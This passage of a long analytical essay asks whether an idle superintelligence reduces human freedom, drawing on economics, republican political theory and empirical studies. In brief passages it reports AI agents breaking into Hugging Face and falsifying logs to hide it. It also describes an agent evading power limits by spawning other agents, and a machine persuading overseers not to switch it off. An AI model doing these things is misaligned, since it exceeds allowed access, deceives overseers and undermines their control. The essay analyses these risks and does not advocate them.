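| Build on the plain | Builds a levee | 30 − 60 = −30 |
| Build on the plain | Builds no levee | 30 − 100 = −70 |

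The best total is 0. But once the houses are there, the government can choose only between −30 and −70, so it builds the levee. The residents foresee this and gain 30 at the government's expense.

Kydland and Prescott express the mistake in a model with two periods. Let *S* be social welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do today and tomorrow, and *π*₂ tomorrow's policy. A government that waits until tomorrow to choose *π*₂ treats *x*₁ as settled, and so leaves out the term

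(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)

The first factor is how much the expectation of tomorrow's policy changes what people do today. The second is how much that change matters to society, both directly and through its effect on what people do tomorrow. Waiting is harmless only if one of these factors is zero. Neither is zero on the flood plain, because the expectation of a levee persuades people to build there.

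Greater intelligence does not remove the problem. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers agree on a goal and know exactly what their actions will do, and they stress that the failure does not come from short-sightedness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it can arise even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a greedy government or citizens with conflicting aims. It can also arise when people can only partly predict the policy.

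In one respect, a superintelligence would find its promise harder to keep than a government would. The government saves 60 by refusing to build a levee, but a superintelligence could protect the town at almost no cost, so its only reason to refuse is the value it places on leaving people alone. Suppose it values that as much as 10,000 lives. People could then believe that it would ignore a flood that would kill 200, but not a pandemic that would kill a million. They might keep up their levees but stop stockpiling vaccines. If they were right, the superintelligence would not really be idle, and if they were wrong, a million people could die waiting for it.

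The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out the version Buchanan called active. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the giver's ranking listed first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
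| Giver does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver prefers to help whatever the recipient does, since helping raises the giver's payoff from 2 to 4 or from 1 to 3. The recipient knows this and works less, because that gives the recipient 4 instead of 3. If the giver could make help depend on work, the recipient would work, because working would bring 3 and not working would bring 1.

Buchanan's passive version is closer to the case of an idle superintelligence. In Sescon's account, the giver wants to help only if the recipient works less, and the recipient works more only if no help is coming. This leaves two stable outcomes. Either the town maintains its levee and the superintelligence stays idle, or the town neglects its levee and the superintelligence steps in. The town can bring about the second outcome by letting the levee decay, unless it is convinced that no help will come.

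To convince the town that it won't step in, the superintelligence must be willing to let the town flood. As a ProMarket column on the history of economic ideas explains, Buchanan thought that refusing help is painful for the Samaritan, and that most people no longer have the "strategic courage" to do it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage. This is a serious difficulty for the case for openness, because people would want an idle superintelligence to be benevolent in case it ever acted, but its benevolence is a reason to doubt that it will stay idle.

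A defender can reply that a benevolent being might care a great deal about people's independence, and might consider more than the town currently at risk. Governments do keep some promises they later have a reason to break. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously recommend this, because patents give inventors a reason to invent. A superintelligence could build a similar reputation for keeping its promise not to intervene. If it had let ten towns flood, the eleventh would probably repair its levee. But people would die while it built that reputation, and they could infer little from ten floods about what it would do in a pandemic.

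### Rules, withdrawal and self-deletion

Instead of just promising not to intervene, the superintelligence could publish rules for when it will. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same response in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", or different responses that the policymaker specifies in advance. For a superintelligence, a rule against ever intervening would only put the original promise in writing. A rule with exceptions is easier to believe, because it can allow help in the disasters where the superintelligence would be most tempted to give it.

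The exceptions can also reward a government for letting a danger grow. Suppose the superintelligence will prevent any disaster that would otherwise kill more than a million people, and no others. A pandemic would kill 600,000 people if the government closed schools and workplaces, and 1.2 million if it did nothing. If the government acts, the superintelligence stays idle and 600,000 people die, but if the government does nothing, the superintelligence steps in and nobody dies.

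The rules could instead depend on how people behave. According to Sescon, the usual remedies for the Samaritan's dilemma are to announce conditions for help in advance, cut off anyone who breaks them, and leave the decision to an agent instructed to apply those conditions. Dughera and Marciano (2025) discuss Buchanan's similar recommendation to set up institutions that keep people from being personally involved in welfare, in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that private organisations can reduce the problem by adopting such rules, and draws on the history of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

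A superintelligence could follow this advice by rescuing only towns that had maintained their levees and letting a human council decide which towns those were. It would then have to abandon children whose parents had voted against the levee tax, and the council might pity those children as much as the superintelligence did. Factions would also petition the council. A charity's members or a court may be able to make the charity follow its rules, but nobody could make a superintelligence follow its rules unless it had really given up the power to break them.

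The superintelligence would give up some of that power by withdrawing. If it moved 20 light years away, news of a disaster would take 20 years to reach it and it would need at least another 20 to return, so nobody could count on it to stop a flood or a pandemic. The mathematician would get back part of what she had lost, since nobody within reach could answer her question. People would still know that the superintelligence existed and might come back, so they might neglect dangers 200 years in the future.

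They would also have to be sure that the superintelligence had left nothing behind. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around limits on its power by creating other agents that the limits don't cover, or by persuading a human to act for it. A superintelligence could also foresee disasters and prepare for them before it left.

Self-deletion goes furthest, because people who were certain that the superintelligence had destroyed itself and every copy would have nobody to petition, please or wait for. They would lose only a false hope if it would have kept its promise never to help them. But if it would have broken that promise in a pandemic, deletion would take away a real chance of rescue and so count as a large impact compared with staying idle.

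It is difficult to prove that no copies of a superintelligence remain. Engineers could dismantle the original machine in public, but observers would see the same thing whether or not it had hidden a copy. People who trust its word that there are no copies could almost as easily trust its word that it will stay idle.

Even a perfect deletion doesn't restore the never-existed baseline. No superintelligence exists any more, so *e* is zero again, but people, including investors and governments, now know that one can be built, and its builders remember much of how they did it. If this raises the chance of somebody building another from 2% to 10% a year, the chance of a new superintelligence within 20 years rises from about 33% to 88%, and the new one may be neither benevolent nor idle. A student deciding whether to spend ten years training as a medical researcher has nearly as much reason to hesitate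 as before the deletion.

The superintelligence could use its last hours to stop people from building a replacement, by wrecking chip factories, erasing its designs and making its builders forget them. But interfering in human affairs on that huge scale would break its promise to stay idle. To keep the promise, it has to leave people with the knowledge of how to replace it.

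## The case that the power itself is the problem, known or not

A superintelligence that hides, corrects people's reactions or sits idle in full view still has power over them, however well it behaves. It would give up that power if it destroyed itself. Republican political theory, named after the Roman republic and not a modern party, holds that such power makes people unfree even if nobody ever uses it. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets her do whatever she likes. She is still unfree because she can act only with his permission.

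### What domination is

Sparrow takes his definition from *Republicanism* (1997) by the philosopher Philip Pettit. One agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. By "arbitrary" he means unchecked, not cruel or capricious. An idle superintelligence meets all three conditions because it could close the region's medical training programme tomorrow, nobody could stop it, and young people there could otherwise apply.

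Isaiah Berlin thought that a person chooses freely if every option is an open door, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If somebody can shut a door whenever he likes, she goes through it only because he lets her.

A list of people's options leaves out the doorkeeper, because the same doors are open whether or not he is there. Heitzig and Potham's measure has a similar gap if we assume the machine will stay idle. It would still give the woman with eight goals 3 bits, even if a superintelligence could block all eight.

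Most people have some power over each other, so Pettit needs a way to decide how much is too much. People pass his "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer because of it. They need equal security in basic liberties such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs, but not equal wealth. Because the test depends on the reasons people have rather than how they feel, a timid woman whose rights are secure passes and a defiant slave fails. Sparrow argues that nobody could pass it with a superintelligence, because nobody would be its equal.

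### Two different complaints

Sparrow concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree. Only its own wishes would stop it from harming them, so they would be like the pets of a kind owner. He makes two complaints that need to be separated here.

People who knew about the superintelligence would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. Both are effects of knowing about the machine, since neither would happen to people who had never heard of it.

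The other complaint is that the superintelligence dominates people, whether or not they know about it. Pettit says that someone can be dominated without being aware of it. If she finds out years later that another person had such power over her, she will recognise that she was less free at the time than she thought.

| World | Do people try to please a superintelligence? | Does one dominate them? |
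|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence, and no belief in one | No | No |
| A convincing hoax | Yes | No |
| A superintelligence that is unknown and idle | No | Yes |
| A superintelligence that is known and idle | Yes | Yes |

(The hoaxers themselves might dominate people. Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that a reputation for power is power, and anyone who could direct the public's fear of an imaginary machine would have plenty.)

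Concealing the superintelligence can stop people from trying to please it, but cannot end its domination of them. Even if *O*(1, 0, 0) exactly matched the baseline in which it never existed, people would have all the same options but still lack freedom from domination. If keeping the secret depended on lying to people about their options, the superintelligence or its builders would also be interfering with them, because misrepresenting an option counts as interference.

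People can also lose an option without anyone dominating them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes the favorite seat of a woman who boards later. He spoils her plan but does her no injustice. Similarly, the 120 young people who turned away from medical research spoiled the plan of the young woman who still wanted to train, without doing her an injustice.

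The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the basic complaint is about subordination, or ranking below another person, rather than domination. In Pettit's account of this view, subordination exists only if the people involved register the difference in power, for instance if the weaker one feels afraid or grateful. Concealing the difference would then remove the problem. Kolodny also thinks that only human beings can rank above or below one another, so a machine could not subordinate anybody, though the people who controlled it could. Pettit objects that subordination becomes too easy to remedy if it depends on how people register power. If a wife could end her subordination by refusing to feel inferior, one could blame her for failing to do so, while her husband kept all his legal power over her.

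### Whether an unused power makes people unfree

*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) retells an example from Matthew Kramer, who defends the liberal view that freedom is the absence of interference. The example closely resembles an idle superintelligence. A giant is born in a village, so strong and clever that she could subject everyone to her will. She loathes the idea and goes to live in distant hills. The chance that she will ever interfere is effectively zero, and Kramer finds it implausible that she makes the villagers unfree.

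Liberals do count the risk of future interference. If a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance each year of closing a career, the risk over a 40-year working life is about 0.004%. A liberal would say that the career is as open as any career ever is, but a republican would say that everyone in it has a master.

The example is persuasive partly because Kramer stipulates that the giant will stay away, and nobody could be so sure about a superintelligence. That difference helps the republican less than it seems to, because doubt about what the machine will do is doubt about probabilities, which liberals already take into account. The republican has to claim that something is wrong even when the risk is zero, and the giant example still counts somewhat against that claim.

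Boccacci offers a compromise. He accepts that a benevolent master may leave the amount of a slave's freedom unchanged, or even increase it. A slave with a generous master might be able to do more than she could as a destitute free woman. But he argues that domination makes her freedom less valuable. On this view, a hidden and idle superintelligence might leave people with as much freedom as they would have in the baseline, but of poorer quality.

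Critics also say that if unused power is enough for domination, then everybody dominates everybody, because any group of neighbours could band together against you. Pettit replies that domination requires an existing agent that is able to interfere. Your neighbours haven't formed such a group, and an agent that doesn't know it has the means to interfere doesn't yet have the power. This reply makes the republican argument stronger for a superintelligence than for many human cases, since a superintelligence is a single agent that already exists and presumably knows what it can do.

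### God, parents and children

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that Sparrow's reasoning proves too much. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If domination by a friendly superintelligence is reason enough to want it not to exist, people should also want God not to exist, even a perfectly good God who never intervenes. (Divine hiddenness would make no difference, since God would have the same power.)

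A republican could accept this conclusion and also point out that people don't choose whether God exists. Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate its citizens merely by existing, because no agent created or maintains the worldwide system that makes states inescapable. But a superintelligence would have builders who could have chosen not to build it.

Luck himself resists the conclusion about God by denying that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that has or nearly has a superintelligence. In one future, humanity's own superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and the attack goes ahead. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the superintelligence dominates people only in that one. He concludes that people should want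 "optimal" freedom, as much as they can have while a good dominator can still interfere when that is right.

The example shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters, which a republican can accept. It offers less support for an idle superintelligence. Luck's dominator is worth having because it steps in, whereas a superintelligence that never acted would let the aliens die, and people would live under its power without benefiting from it.

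Luck's more familiar example is parenting. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that removing parents' power altogether would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Parents' power over children is a weak parallel for a superintelligence's power over adults. Adults are less vulnerable than children. Children also grow up, and good parents use their power partly to make it unnecessary, whereas adults would never outgrow a superintelligence's power. Courts and social workers can remove a child from a parent who abuses that power, but no court could remove adults from a superintelligence. It might well understand their interests better than a parent understands a toddler's, but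 people don't normally lose control of their lives to whoever understands them best. A client is entitled to make an investment even if her banker knows it is foolish.

### A superintelligence that could not interfere

If power is the problem, one solution might be to build a superintelligence that is unable to act against people's interests. Sparrow distinguishes this from a machine that could but is certain never to want to. He thinks the second machine still dominates people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To keep people free, the designers would have to make the desire to harm them impossible. He doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent.

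Luck finds this last doubt unconvincing, because most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun and they are still agents. This seems right, but then it is hard to see why the impossibility of a desire should matter so much. Suppose a master's character makes him incapable of wanting to hurt his slave. The law still lets him sell her, and he could do so if he somehow came to want to. Pettit defines domination by what an agent could do if its will changed, so by his definition this master dominates her as much as one who could be tempted.

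A machine that cannot act against people's interests may still act for their supposed benefit. It could move a town off the flood plain to keep the residents safe, even if they wanted to stay. It would then be putting its own judgement in place of theirs, which Pettit treats as a clear case of domination. To avoid this, the machine would have to be unable to interfere without their permission, whatever it thought was good for them.

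Limiting what a superintelligence can do would be better than limiting what it wants. A superintelligence with no means of affecting human affairs would not dominate anyone, and if people could verify that it had none, they would also stop expecting it to rescue them. But somebody would have installed the limit, and anyone who could remove it would have a new kind of power over everyone else.

### Contestable control

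On Pettit's account, people can live under a powerful government without domination as long as they share control over it. Laws and divided powers limit what officials may do. Citizens choose who holds office and can challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. People who lose out from a decision should then have good reason to think it was just tough luck, not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. If a superintelligence under this kind of control built a levee for one town and not another, residents of the second town could appeal, and could help replace the system if it kept passing over towns like theirs.

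People probably could not keep such control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligence with an independent central bank. The bank's independence is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. A formal right to overrule a superintelligence would be worth little if nobody could use it in practice. For example, a council of twelve might have the power to switch the machine off by majority vote, but a machine that could talk anyone into anything could always persuade enough members to leave it on. *Cognitive Comparability* argues that institutional reform, the usual republican response to domination, does not address the cause when domination comes from the gap in capability. Several superintelligences could check one another, like the branches of a government, but people would then depend on the machines'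 rivalry.

Contestable control also leaves the knowledge effect in place, because people cannot contest a power they have never heard of. It would probably weaken some reactions and strengthen others. Members of parliament who could overrule the superintelligence would have less reason to appease it, but petitioning it would become an ordinary part of politics.

### Public authorisation

Another remedy is to ask people before building a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000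 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an accompanying text that mentions losses of freedom, dignity and control. It also reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo.

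Public support matters a lot to republicans, but it would not be enough by itself. Pettit holds that a constraint reduces someone's freedom even if she welcomes it, so people who vote for a master still have one, as do those who voted against him and children born later. Authorisation would protect people's freedom only if they could later withdraw it, which requires the control that a superintelligence makes very difficult. The Statement's demand for controllability is therefore closer to the republican position than its demand for public support, although control by the company that built the machine would not satisfy a republican.

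A vote would also start the knowledge effect early, because students would hear years of argument about the machine before anyone built it. But voters, unlike people who learn of a finished superintelligence, could consider beforehand what they stood to lose. They could approve the machine only if the medical training programme was funded, or reject it because they valued the programme more.

### Not building one

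Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider doing AI research at all if it might really lead to superintelligence. Luck compares the stakes to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Nobody would need to know the odds of a crash before refusing. If the best possible superintelligence still leaves people unfree, the same reasoning applies to building one. The analogy assumes that lost freedom outweighs every benefit, such as cures for diseases, but Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept being an AI's pets.

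Not building a superintelligence is the most reliable way to prevent it from dominating people. Somebody might still build one later, but under Pettit's distinction that is only a possibility of domination, which people should worry about in proportion to how likely it is. A ban would need inspectors with power over laboratories and chip factories, and that power could itself become a form of domination. But the inspectors would be human, and courts and voters have some practice in controlling humans.

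A ban on building a superintelligence would shrink the knowledge effect but not eliminate it, because people can react to a superintelligence they only expect. Suppose a ban cuts the chance that somebody builds one from 10% to 1% a year. A student starting ten years of medical training would then face about a 10% chance of seeing a superintelligence before she finishes, instead of 65%. She would still have to consider whether the ban will last. A ban the public can lift gives her less certainty than a permanent one, but a permanent ban would take the decision away from later voters.

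## How much does an unused power change behaviour?

One student who hesitates to start ten years of medical training makes little difference to anyone else's options, but a thousand such students might. If knowing about an idle superintelligence changes people's options only slightly, then *O*(1, 1, 0) is close to the never-existed baseline, and the superintelligence has little reason to hide or to correct anyone's reactions. Only the republican complaint about its power would remain. If the change is large, people's options are very different from those they would have had without the superintelligence, even though it stays idle.

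Nobody can run the ideal study, which would keep a superintelligence idle and compare people who know about it with people who don't. The best substitutes come from human institutions that had a power and did not use it, or that were already using one when the public found out. Studies of what people believe about AI add a little evidence.

### A programme that never bought a bond

In the summer of 2012, investors were charging Italy and Spain high interest rates, partly because they feared that the euro might break up and that these countries would repay their debts in weaker currencies. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 2 August he said it might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank published the terms of a programme for doing so, called Outright Monetary Transactions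 (OMT). The ECB set no limit in advance on how much it might buy, but it would attach conditions and concentrate on bonds with up to three years left to run. No government ever asked for the programme, and the ECB never bought a bond under it.

*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) estimates how the three announcements changed bond yields, the annual return that investors demand. It uses daily data from January 2007 to February 2013 to measure how yields moved on the day of each announcement and the day after. Other news could also have moved yields on those days, so the paper accounts for surprises in 151 kinds of economic release, measured as the gaps between published figures and forecasts.

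| Country | Change in 2-year yield (percentage points) | Change in 10-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | −1.75 | −0.69 |
| Spain | −2.09 | −0.97 |
| France | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Germany | +0.07 | +0.23 |

The falls were largest in the countries and maturities that the programme was meant for, which is good evidence that the announcements caused them. Without an adjustment for other news, the estimated falls are slightly larger. By lowering borrowing costs, the announcements changed what governments could do as well as what investors chose. A government that borrows €10 billion for two years at two percentage points less saves about €200 million a year, which it can spend on hospitals or return to taxpayers.

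The effect was also large compared with what the ECB achieves by changing interest rates. In Altavilla and colleagues' model, raising the bank's overnight rate by one percentage point raises two-year yields by about 0.4 points. If that relationship holds for bigger changes, the unused programme lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields about as much as a five-point cut in the overnight rate would have.

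The study then simulated the next three years with and without the lower yields. Total output in Italy and Spain was between 1.5% and 2% higher with them, although the model gave roughly a one in five chance that the effect was zero or negative. The simulation assumes that yields stayed lower for all three years, but the direct measurements cover at most five days after each announcement. The falls did not reverse in that time.

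The ECB existed and could create euros throughout, so *e* did not change. It bought nothing, so *a* was zero in the most important sense. But *k* changed, specifically investors' beliefs about the bank's willingness to act. On 2 August, ten-year yields in Italy and Spain rose by about 0.3 percentage points, and the next day two-year yields fell by more than 0.6 points. Draghi had promised nothing new overnight, so investors had apparently reconsidered what he meant.

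But Draghi's words were themselves an action, chosen to change behaviour. If an idle superintelligence said anything, it would promise not to step in. In terms of Lucas's tax credit, Draghi raised *q*, the chance that the power would be used, whereas the superintelligence would be trying to lower *q* to zero. The OMT case shows how much an unused power can change behaviour when people think its owner would use it, and it probably sets a rough upper limit on the effect of a superintelligence that people expect to stay idle.

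The programme worked by changing what investors expected of one another. An investor who fears that everyone else will sell has a reason to sell first. A buyer with unlimited money removes that reason, and so never has to buy. Unused power may therefore have its largest effects where people's decisions depend on what they expect others to do. For example, people may not enrol in a training course that needs 200 students if they expect it to close for lack of numbers. The effect may be smaller on someone deciding whether to write a novel, because that doesn't require others to make the same choice.

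### Readers who learned about surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden about how the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring the internet. The news changed what people knew but not the agency's capacity, so of the cases here, this one most cleanly separates knowledge of a power from the power itself.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in total. The articles matched terrorism keywords on a list from the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and looked for a sudden drop between them or a change in slope.

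He found both an immediate drop and a change in trend after he removed the article on Hamas, which had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Views of the other 47 articles fell at once by about 24%. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013, and afterwards they shrank by about 26,000 a month.

Some of the drop in views of terrorism articles was part of a wider fall across English Wikipedia at the same time. Penney therefore compared the 30 articles that a panel of internet users rated most sensitive with articles that readers had less reason to avoid.

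| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change after the disclosures | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (30 most sensitive) | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The extra fall for the sensitive articles was 7, 11 or 24 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The smallest figure is a problem for Penney because it comes from the comparison with the security articles, which he thought were the most similar. Finding a statistically significant drop in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. When he corrected for each month's tendency to resemble the one before, the falls became 25% and 7%, and this 18-point gap supports him better.

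Legal scholars had doubted for decades that anyone could demonstrate chilling effects. Frederick Schauer, who gave an early account of the theory, thought in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", and Leslie Kendrick later called its empirical basis "flimsy". Daniel Solove pointed out that nobody can be certain what people would have said or done without surveillance. The same problem arises when comparing people's behaviour with what it would have been had the superintelligence never existed. Judges have been sceptical too. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs complained that the existence of an Army system for collecting data on civilians inhibited their speech. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because they could not show a specific harm, present or threatened.

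Penney's evidence that an effect exists is stronger than his evidence that it lasts. If the Hamas article is included, the sudden drop is over 30%, but the later decline disappears and views keep rising. Leaving it out is sensible, since a war is an obvious cause of the extra traffic. Still, the evidence for a lasting change depends heavily on excluding one article out of 48.

The study isolates *O*(1, 1, *a*) − *O*(1, 0, *a*), where *a* is the surveillance. This is the effect of knowing about a power already in use, whereas an idle superintelligence would not be reading anybody's browsing history. But Penney knew of no evidence that the authorities had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia, so readers were responding to something they imagined might happen. They were also responding to the discovery of a secret. If the agency had announced its programme from the start, people might have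 trusted it more and changed their reading habits less, or might never have formed those habits.

Penney measured what people chose to read. Every article stayed online, so readers could still look up dirty bombs.

### Banks that expect a rescue

People on a flood plain who expect rescue may stop paying for their levee. Similarly, a bank that expects the state to save it can take bigger risks, and this is well documented. Comparing rescued banks with others is not enough to measure this effect, because a bank may need rescuing through bad luck as well as bad behaviour, as Dam and Koetter explain in *Bank Bailouts, Interventions, and Moral Hazard*. In their model, a bank first chooses how much risk to take, knowing roughly how likely a bailout would be. If it then gets into trouble, the regulator decides whether to save it.

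Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics in Germany to test whether banks take more risk when they expect a bailout. Political conditions in a region helped to explain whether a troubled bank was bailed out but not, they argue, how risky the region's banks were to begin with. So if banks took more risk where politics made a bailout more likely, the expectation of rescue was probably the reason. Their data cover every recorded capital injection and distressed exit in German banking from 1995 to 2006. When the expected chance of a bailout rose by two standard deviations, a large change, the probability that a bank got into official distress rose from 6.6% to 9.4%, an increase of about two-fifths.

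The estimate depends on the assumption that politics affected banks' risk-taking only through expected bailouts. If the politicians who favoured bailouts also encouraged banks to lend to weak local firms, some of the extra risk came from that encouragement.

In a working paper from the same project, Dam and Koetter (2011) found that regulators' action against a bank's managers reduced the extra risk, penalties reduced it less, and warnings had no effect. An idle superintelligence could do none of these, since even a warning would be an action.

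These banks were responding to what they expected regulators to do, so the study bears on the part of *k* that concerns future action. But unlike the ECB, the regulators had used their power, and the banks had seen them use it. Hett and Schmidt show how much such a record can matter. They found that investors in American financial firms paid less attention to how risky each firm was after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and almost none after Lehman Brothers failed later that year. Letting one bank fail evidently did not persuade investors that the others would not be rescued, perhaps because governments went on to rescue so many of them.

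If a superintelligence had never rescued anybody, people would have less evidence about whether it would rescue them. The town on the flood plain would have no record of help in past floods, so it would have to guess from the machine's reputation for benevolence, as German banks guessed from the local government's politics.

### What people do when they expect more from AI

Most studies of AI involve systems that act, which makes them less relevant to an unused power than they would otherwise be. The best-known individual case is Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the strongest Go players in the world. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat him four games to one. He retired in November 2019, explaining that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent he could not beat.

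Lee's retirement looks like the case of the mathematician who loses interest in a question that a machine could settle at once. He could still have entered tournaments but no longer had a reason to, though most other professionals did not retire. But AlphaGo had acted by playing him in public, and by the time he retired his rivals could practise against similar programs. In the notation this is *O*(1, 1, *a*), and it is hard to say whether he would have stopped if DeepMind had only announced that it had a program which could beat him and would never play.

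*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested the effect of belief more directly, using a version of Newcomb's problem. In the standard puzzle, a player can take only a closed box, or take both the box and some visible money. The box holds a larger prize only if a predictor guessed that the player would leave the visible money behind, so leaving it makes sense mainly to someone who trusts the predictor. Some participants had an AI predictor and others a random one, and the two groups responded very differently, whether or not the AI was interactive. This suggests that beliefs about an AI's abilities can change how people respond even when its only power over them is a guess it has already made. But the game lasts only a few minutes, so the result may not apply to larger decisions such as choosing a career.

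Evidence on employers points the other way. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) surveyed employers about AI in white-collar work and gave a randomly chosen group information about automation. The information changed their beliefs and their plans to adopt AI, but it hardly changed the share of firms that advertised jobs between April and August 2025 (by between −0.19 and +0.50 percentage points). It also did not make employers much more likely to look up AI tools, although about 81% of them were doing so anyway.

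This is a warning about surveys, because people who say that a superintelligence would change their plans may be sincere and still not change them. But five months is a short time for a firm that rarely hires. The information also concerned useful software that firms had a reason to buy, whereas a superintelligence that outperforms every human but refuses to work gives them nothing to buy.

There are few experiments of this kind on the decisions that matter most here, such as how long to study, which career to enter, how much to save and whether to have children. Expectations about the next thirty years should also affect these decisions most.

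### Institutions named after a superintelligence

Governments have started to use the term "superintelligence" in the names of their arrangements. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework with four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November.

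Taken at face value, these institutions are meant for a machine that nobody has built. That would make them evidence that expecting a superintelligence changes how governments behave while *e* is still zero.

The name is weak evidence for this, because the White House uses it for any advanced AI, including systems already on sale. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose an official definition within 60 days. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the same change of name. The White House justified the new term by what "today's frontier systems" can do, in a statement quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

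Both governments also had incidents involving existing systems to react to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which seems to be a response to such incidents.

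One way to tell whether an arrangement responds to expected AI or to AI people have already experienced is to ask which parts would be pointless if AI never improved again. Very little of the accord would be pointless. The incident channel would still be useful, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already capable enough to need one. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he hoped to exchange methods of testing models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Those aims look further ahead, but they would be sensible for current models too.

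It is also too early to say that these institutions have changed anyone's options. A week after Bessent spoke, the talks had not yet happened, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

### Whether the effects fade

People might get used to a superintelligence, as they get used to living near an airport. Some researchers expected this of online surveillance, because internet users adapt quickly to new norms and often behave as if privacy hardly mattered to them. Penney's data run for 14 months after the disclosures, which is long enough to count against a very rapid recovery but too short to show what happened over ten years.

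A small study suggests that fear can soften. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) reports interviews with students before and after a course in which they used AI tools. Many began with dread about their future careers and ended with more moderate views, and some had found a niche that they thought AI would not affect much. But they calmed down by using the tools and discovering their limits, which nobody could do with an idle superintelligence.

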